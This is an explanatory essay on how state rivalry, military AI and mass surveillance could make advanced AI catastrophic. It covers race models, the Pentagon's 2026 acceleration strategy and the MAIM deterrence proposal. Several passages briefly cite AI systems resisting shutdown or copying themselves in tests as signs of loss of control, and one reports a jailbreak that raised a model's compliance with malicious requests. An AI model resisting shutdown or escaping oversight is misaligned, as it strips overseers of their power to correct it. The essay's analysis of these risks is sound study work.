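# How national security competition, military use and state surveillance could turn advanced AI into a catastrophe

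## The three channels and how they differ from a model acting on its own

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising large bodies of text, analysing technical material and helping to plan multi-step tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think tank's study of AI and global security, describes these abilities as dual-use. A model that helps a defender find weak points in a computer network can also help an attacker exploit them.

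States want advanced AI models for defence, intelligence and internal security. Those uses could cause harm on a very large scale through three channels: competition between states, military use and state surveillance. Much writing on AI risk instead concerns loss of control, in which a model pursues goals that no operator asked for and people cannot stop or correct it. The three channels can cause harm even when AI systems work as intended.

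### What states want AI for

Militaries and intelligence services mostly want speed and reach from AI. Intelligence services collect far more than their analysts can read, and an hour-old report of a target's location is of little use to a commander. On 5 June 2026 President Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026) to the heads of the State, Treasury, War, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the CIA and the FBI, among others. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the memorandum calls on national security agencies to adopt AI faster and rules out "unlawful surveillance activities". How much that limits surveillance depends on how strict the law is.

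The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without telling the public. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the military expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, check reports from several sensors against one another, and process far more intelligence than any human staff could. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that by December officials were working to deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

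### The channels, with an example of each

Competition between states does harm through what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. The problem is worst where defensive and offensive preparations look alike. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives an example from nuclear strategy, where deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. If one state used AI to analyze sensor data and track its rival's missile submarines, it might want only early warning. But the rival could not be sure of that. It would fear that its deterrent would not survive a first strike, and in a crisis it would come under pressure to escalate first. This could happen without any AI system taking part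 in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible the scenario is, but they saw a similar pressure in cyber operations, where states already feel they must break into each other's networks before a crisis begins.

Military use covers everything from software that recommends targets to weapons that pick their own. Its characteristic danger is unwanted escalation, in which a conflict grows larger or more violent, possibly to the point of nuclear use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a "flash war" in which several states automate their defences, one system makes an error, and attacks and counter-attacks follow too quickly for anyone to step in. The analogy is with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and erased a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. The stock market soon recovered, but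 the damage from a war might not be reversible.

Surveillance becomes a danger of this size when it turns into mass surveillance, the collection and analysis of data on a whole population rather than just named suspects. Past dictatorships needed very large numbers of willing officials to watch and control everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a government that hands this work to AI, so that an ever smaller group can control the population without those officials. The result is a concentration of power that other people and institutions can no longer check. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect such a regime to last longer, because many past ones fell at a moment of weakness, such as the dictator's death, and AI could keep the leadership's methods in use through such a moment.

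*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), grades crises by how well states can cope with them. A catastrophic event requires the highest levels of state response and at first exceeds them, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential one threatens to overwhelm every state and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. This scale suits wars better than tyranny, because a surveillance state can function well while causing the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues fill the gap by counting a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Together, the two definitions suggest a workable threshold for catastrophe: deaths on a scale that defeats a state's first response, any use of nuclear weapons in war, or rule that the people under it can no longer reverse. The first two are easy to recognise, but the third is much harder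 to identify because nobody living under a new regime can know that it will last.

### In, on and out of the loop

Disputes about military AI are often about what a person does before a weapon fires. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the system can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and may intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody needs to act after activation, and the weapon is called an autonomous weapon system. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the three academic terms to the Pentagon's terms "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous".

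The level of human control is partly a policy choice. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still decides whether to attack each target. The hardware allows less human control than the operating procedure requires, so a government could relax the procedure without building anything new. This is why the April doctrine drew attention. It describes present practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

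Autonomy does not require frontier AI either. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters unaided. Newer cases are harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues call a March 2020 drone strike in Libya the likely first use of fully autonomous drones, but Just Security notes that the manufacturer of the drone at issue, the Kargu-2, disputes that description.

A decision-support system ranks, summarises or recommends without firing any weapon itself, and a person formally decides. How much the person adds depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who approves every recommendation unread is only formally involved in the decision. Just Security points out that the Pentagon's categories concern the weapon, and that it is unclear where they would place AI agents (systems that use tools to take a series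 of actions with little or no human direction between steps) that propose a plan of attack before anyone aims a weapon.

### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, most analysts divided the risks from AI into misuse and accident. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, in the clearest cases out of malice. Accident meant a system behaving in ways its makers had not intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the tool or the system that failed. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises from actors' incentives and interactions without anyone intending it or any system malfunctioning.

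Their example was the European railways of 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions made under uncertainty into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so the case fits neither of the older categories, accident and misuse. Imagining one person behaving better helps to tell the categories apart. Removing a malicious user's access or making an engineer more careful would considerably reduce the risk of misuse or accident. One person's better behaviour would barely reduce a structural risk, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressure.

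Structure can also produce what looks like an ordinary accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person whom it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw the same logic in a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and this put it at a disadvantage. The 2026 targeting doctrine similarly says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

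Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ground into four sources of catastrophe, each with its own kind of cause:

- malicious use, where the cause is intentional;
- an AI race, where it is structural;
- organisational risks, where it is accidental;
- rogue AIs, where it is internal to the system.

In this scheme, state surveillance falls under malicious use, military automation under the race, and loss of control under rogue AIs. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It has no separate heading for rivalry between states, so a reader who relied on that list alone could miss it.

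The labels have critics. One reader of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took its point to be that negligence is neither "accident" nor "misuse", because nobody intended the harm but somebody is still to blame. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That is a problem with arms races, where leaders often say that the rival left them no choice. The categories are more useful for sorting causes than for assigning guilt, and most real disasters would have more than one cause.

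### A test for telling them apart

In all three channels, the AI system does what its operator asked, or fails while doing it, and the harm comes from the operator's aim or from how operators react to one another. This differs from loss of control, in which the system pursues something nobody asked for.

The false alarm of September 1983 shows how the test works. The Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report mistaken and did not pass it on. The system failed badly at its assigned task, but it had no aim of its own. If war had followed, the causes would have been a faulty warning and two governments primed to expect an attack, so the case belongs under military use and competition.

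Definitions of loss of control vary in ways that matter for the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a wider definition, which covers any case where operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override the system's objectives, and counts security incidents from July 2026 at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute as examples. Under the narrower definition, an incident that ends with the operators back in charge is only a warning of loss of control. The Singapore document treats laboratory results on shutdown resistance and self-replication as evidence about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems could escape permanently. It also raises the case of people deliberately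 releasing a highly autonomous system. If the system then pursues ends of its own, the test counts the resulting harm as loss of control because nobody asked for it, even though somebody intended the release.

The four dangers differ most in who could stop them.

| Danger | Whose intention is at work | Likely first warning sign | Who could stop it | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
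| Interstate competition | Each government's wish to be safe; none need want the outcome | Officials cite a rival as the reason to drop a test or a limit | The rivals together; one acting alone may change little | Hardly; a more dependable system may alarm the rival more |
| Military use | A commander's aim, which error or speed carries too far | False alarms, or attacks that nobody had time to check | The government and commanders who field the system | In part; it could reduce failures but not reckless orders |
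| State surveillance | The rulers' | Collection spreads from named suspects to everyone | Courts, legislatures, voters and officials, while they still have power | No; it may make the rulers' tool more reliable |
| Loss of control | No operator's | Models resist shutdown or copy themselves in tests | Developers and operators, if they act early enough | Yes; this is the problem it addresses |

### What an obedient model would leave unsolved

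Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals it is meant to pursue. If researchers completely solved alignment in the simplest sense, so that every model did exactly what its operator asked, the danger of losing control of AI would largely disappear. The other dangers would remain, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI as capable as people at cognitive tasks. If AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, a group that controlled an aligned AGI could use it to dominate the world. And if governments believed it would give that advantage, even wrongly, they would have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from building it first.

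Obedience could even make matters worse. Soviet protocol in 1983 called for treating the warning as a real attack, but an officer used his own judgement and prevented a possible war. A machine that followed the protocol would have passed the alarm up the chain of command. Surveillance has a similar problem, because the officials a regime can replace with AI might have refused an order.

If alignment means more than obedience, a well-made model might refuse to help with a massacre or a coup. But someone has to decide which orders the model will refuse, and a government that controls its training can make that decision itself.

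The channels can also lead to loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition pushes states to deploy unsafe systems and hand them decisions, so a race can cause a loss of control that none of them wants. The evidence for such links is still thin. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which examines wars outside the great-power rivalry, rates the mechanisms linking those wars to loss of control as less well grounded than those leading to great-power escalation or catastrophic terrorism.

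## The case that falling behind a rival is the greater danger

Many people in the American government and AI industry accept that rushing AI development is dangerous but still want their country to hurry, because they think losing to a rival would be worse. The rival they mean is nearly always China.

### The argument step by step

The case starts from the belief that advanced AI could decide which countries hold military and economic power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is among those who believe this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pictures a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research and 10 million to intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second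 World War. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that makes the argument more fully, adds that better AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and AI itself, so an early lead could grow.

Slowing down would have little downside if China slowed down too. But Anthropic says China's leaders badly want to lead in AI and have put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), already uses DeepSeek's commercial models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

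The argument also holds only if a rival's dominance would be worse than the harm haste may cause. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Such repression could spread much further with AI doing the work of human enforcers. If the government that did this also had the strongest military, no outside power could restrain it.

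In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A country 12 to 24 months ahead would have time to stop and check, so on this argument safety is a reason to move faster. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese companies would be as careful as American ones if they led. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American reference models.

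Anthropic would benefit commercially from the chip export controls it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. That is a good reason to check its figures, but it doesn't make its argument wrong.

### What the Pentagon ordered

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, better known as the AI Acceleration Strategy. In it Defense Secretary Hegseth tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future.

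Hegseth therefore orders seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader, and wants users to see a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Suppliers must enable the department to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and this will be a primary criterion in its purchasing. Contracts must also permit "any lawful use".

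Hegseth counts testing and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring rules. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that does not come from statute. Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomous weapons, is policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. The strategy does not mention the directive.

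Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment", estimate either of the risks he compares, or name a failure rate that would stop a project. He expects failure to speed up learning, and the strategy calls for speed in both office software and battle management. His attitude is sensible for office software, where a bad answer usually wastes an hour of someone's time, but much harder to defend for battle management, where the same error could kill people before anyone learns from it.

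### What OpenAI heard from national security officials

A month later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a more hesitant account. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) based *AI and International Security* on interviews with senior figures in national security, economics and science. They thank 18 people by name, including the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and senior managers of American weapons laboratories. All 18 work or worked at American institutions, one of them as OpenAI's chief economist, and the paper has no count of how many people held each view. It is a good guide to what worries experienced American officials, but it cannot show how a rival would react.

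Pruet and colleagues sort the effects of AI into three dimensions and pick out one open question in each:

- deterrence and the use of force, where they ask whether AI will greatly speed up militarily important science;
- the resources behind national power, where they ask whether a country with far more computing power would become far stronger;
- states' ability to understand their rivals, where they ask whether AI will shorten the time for which governments can keep secrets.

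Their main example, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, is the tracking of nuclear missile submarines. Suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made what was once a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed. A country put at a disadvantage by such a change could not fix the problem in time by spending more. Whether AI can speed up science this much is still unsettled. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, and the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI could slow science down by making flawed theories more useful.

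The paper also contains a serious objection to the case for speed. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader, because attacking would leave it worse off and it could tolerate waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage, the country that is behind has a much stronger reason to strike the leader's AI programme first. So pulling ahead is most likely to start a war under the same conditions that make falling behind most dangerous. Pruet and colleagues do not claim to know whether the benefits will arrive gradually or abruptly, and none of their interviewees was confident of predicting it.

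Many interviewees cared more about whether a military could absorb AI than about who had the best model. Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb the technology is like a guest at a feast who cannot open his mouth. This supports the Pentagon's push for adoption. It also means a country could lead in AI research and still fall behind in military use of it.

### Amodei's rule for democracies

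In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called China "the country with the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States" in AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

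The rule is stricter at home than abroad. Amodei completely rejects using AI for mass surveillance of, or mass propaganda against, a democracy's own population. He sees legitimate defensive uses for autonomous weapons and AI strategists, but worries that they would leave too few "fingers on the button". He allows a great deal against autocracies, including using intelligence services to weaken them from the inside. In his later essay, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries and require members to reject AI-powered repression.

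This rule is stricter than the Pentagon's standard, which allows whatever the law permits. But the government that wants a new capability would also judge whether using it was autocratic. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's own products could strengthen autocracy at home, because the company had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and its partner Palantir helps the US immigration service track down migrants. The rule also doesn't address reliability, so a democracy could follow it exactly and still field an inadequately tested weapon.

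### The same reasoning in Beijing

Chinese strategists make a similar argument about falling behind the United States. According to Anthropic, PLA strategists see "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces, as the way to catch up with and then surpass the American military. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Executives at leading Chinese labs have said they fear falling further behind because they don't have enough chips.

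An American company chose these remarks to support tighter export controls, so they are poor evidence of how many Chinese leaders think this way. But it is easy to see why a Chinese leader might, because from Beijing the United States looks like the rival that will not hold back. Its defence secretary has declared a race, its companies lead, and one of their chief executives wants to cut off China's supply of chips and undermine autocracies from within. A Chinese planner who fears American dominance as much as Amodei fears Chinese dominance would also decide to hurry, though the two countries cannot both end up ahead.

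### A break-even calculation

A calculation with invented numbers makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an AI catastrophe caused by haste counts as a loss of 100, a rival's victory counts as a loss of 60, and the two cannot both happen. If the country goes fast, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance that the rival wins. If it goes slow, the chance of catastrophe is 4% and the rival's chance of winning is *q*.

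- Expected loss from going fast: 0.10 × 100 + 0.10 × 60 = 16
- Expected loss from going slow: 0.04 × 100 + *q* × 60 = 4 + 60*q*

The two are equal when *q* is 20%. The country should go fast only if slowing down would give the rival a better chance than that.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The choice flips at 30% if the rival's victory is only half as bad, a loss of 30, or if the loss stays at 60 but haste brings a 16% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%. If the rival's victory is as bad as the catastrophe, the choice flips at 16%. Hegseth places the United States on the side of this threshold that favors speed without estimating any of these quantities.

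The rival's reaction matters even more. If the rival speeds up in response, so that its chance of winning is 20% whatever the country does, going fast has an expected loss of 22 and going slow has an expected loss of 16. Speed is worth its risks only if it lowers the rival's chance of winning.

### How far China trails

Several groups have measured the American lead. The research group Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

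| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the index, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open-weight models in 2025 |
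| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models from any country, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

How far Chinese models lag American ones depends heavily on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels. A military planner should care more about the cyber test than the text ranking.

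Lags in time are also easy to confuse with gaps in score. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the two countries' top models only 2.7% apart. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its own index since September 2024, so a seven-month lag amounts to about eight points. Epoch AI notes that this is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Yet in its comparison of open and closed models, it equates the same eight points with a lag of only four months, so any figure in months is approximate.

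The best reason to think the American lead could widen is the gap in chip production. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. But Chinese labs have smuggled in chips, rented computing power abroad and trained their models on answers taken from American ones. Each new American model gives them more to copy, which costs less than inventing it themselves.

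### Whether a lead of months is enough

In Amodei's analogy, the swordsmen are three years behind, and Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. Most measurements put the US lead at four to eight months. That is shorter than the argument requires, though the United States might gain a long enough lead if export controls worked much better. A lead of a few months could also matter more than it does today if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically.

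Even a short lead is useful for some things. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But nobody has shown that seven months is enough to work out whether a new model is safe to trust with a battle plan, which is much harder than fixing known kinds of flaw.

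A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses the time for safety work. The Pentagon wants to be able to field each new model within 30 days, which leaves little time to check it. A company deciding whether to delay a model can't rely on the American lead over China either, because its closest competitors are other American companies. If Anthropic spent seven months testing a model, it might still be ahead of China's Moonshot at the end but well behind OpenAI.

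## The case that rivalry itself is the danger

In the break-even calculation, speed was worth its risks only if it lowered the rival's chance of winning. A rival that reasons the same way will hurry too, and both will then run a higher risk of catastrophe without getting further ahead. Neither side wants that result or can be sure of avoiding it by slowing down alone. People who see rivalry itself as the danger therefore think the argument for speed adds to it.

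### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

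A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. In the break-even calculation, a rival's victory was a loss of 60 and a catastrophe was a loss of 100, so *e* was 0.6.

The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, the most able team usually wins and skimping on safety helps little, but when µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

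Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or stay at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

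The formula for the chance of disaster changes with what the teams know. In the table, *k* stands for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, smaller µ | Chance of disaster, larger µ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0, if µ ≥ *en* |
| Only its own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*), if µ < *k* | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ *k* |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ *e* |

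### Two teams, with numbers

Two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, neither knowing its own or the other's capability, would each win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both chose complete safety. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1 would win about 60% of the time, and its expected payoff would rise to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they stop cutting only when both reach 0.5. At that point the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been had both stayed completely safe.

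The same formulas, still with µ = 1, give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (high µ). In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

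Teams are safest when they have no information about their rivals or themselves. Learning about rivals lowers the risk in the rows with an enmity of 0.5, but with two teams, full enmity and µ = 3, it doubles the risk from 15% to 30%.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's companies publish test scores and study each other's releases, so the case in which every team's capability is known is probably closer to reality. In that case, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger falls as the lead grows.

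That result gives some support to both camps. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that near-equality with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom in norms, and concludes that the United States should seek decisive superiority. Someone who fears the race would rather reduce the enmity. The model can't show which approach is better, because it sets each team's capability by chance and doesn't let anyone spend money to widen the gap. It also assumes that the race has a single finish line and that precautions only slow a team down, though a company may sell more of a product its customers trust.

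### Why a country might strike first

The teams in the model can only hurry, but states can also attack each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) follow the reasoning of a country losing a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival's ASI could disable the country's nuclear deterrent, the country would have to act before the rival finished building the ASI.

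A full-scale attack would be suicidal, but leaders might believe they could launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories without it escalating, whether they used cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

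A country could start a war over a rival's AI project that would probably have failed. Suppose domination by the rival counts as a loss of 100 and a limited war as a loss of 30. A strike that is sure to work then makes sense once the chance of domination exceeds 30%. The leading country can foresee this and may be tempted to strike first.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how real the threat is. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will ever make a disarming nuclear strike safe to attempt. The attacker couldn't rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, a country could survive falling behind, and a preventive attack would be a terrible mistake.

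Governments might still make that mistake. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends mostly on openness, but a country that fears an attack on its data centres has a good reason to hide its progress.

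A race could also make existing disputes more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the urge to attack a rival's AI project as a deterrent. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM a country disables a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage its project.

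States would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects. If they found one that threatened them, they would move to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres. The most extreme step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, let rivals see into their data centres, and build the centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

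The clearest trigger they give is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. This could turn a small lead into a decisive one and could also lead to a loss of control.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets out what a threat needs in order to deter:

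- The rival cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line, both sides know where the line is, and the other side can see when the rival crosses it.
- The country making the threat has the means and the will to carry it out, and the damage would outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.
- The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

MAIM has trouble with most of these. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, focuses on whether countries could see enough of their rivals' progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is far harder to spot. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold fears that the United States might sabotage what was only a national cloud-computing project,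 or miss a real breakthrough until too late. Spying would also cause trouble, because stolen files that reveal a rival's progress also help the thief catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan would improve visibility through inspections. MIRI sees this as circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections a country may not know when to carry out the threat. Solving this might require threatening things that have nothing to do with dangerous AI, which looks a lot like blackmail.

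The red line is also hard to place. AI takes over research work gradually, so there may be no single day when a rival crosses it. MIRI adds that a full recursion might go too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, and that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while a rise in the share of research done by AI might be visible only inside the company.

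In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that victims may not know who attacked them and may be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer, which is that MAIM works by stopping the victim's AI project, so the victim doesn't need to know who attacked it and neither side needs a retaliatory force.

It is less clear that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm built to wreck Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both countries' projects but did not stop them.

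Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that the threat of sabotage may give a rival no reason to hold back, because a country that gives up its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful even if the rival never gives up. Sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods would push the rival towards safer ones, and defending against sabotage would take money away from its research.

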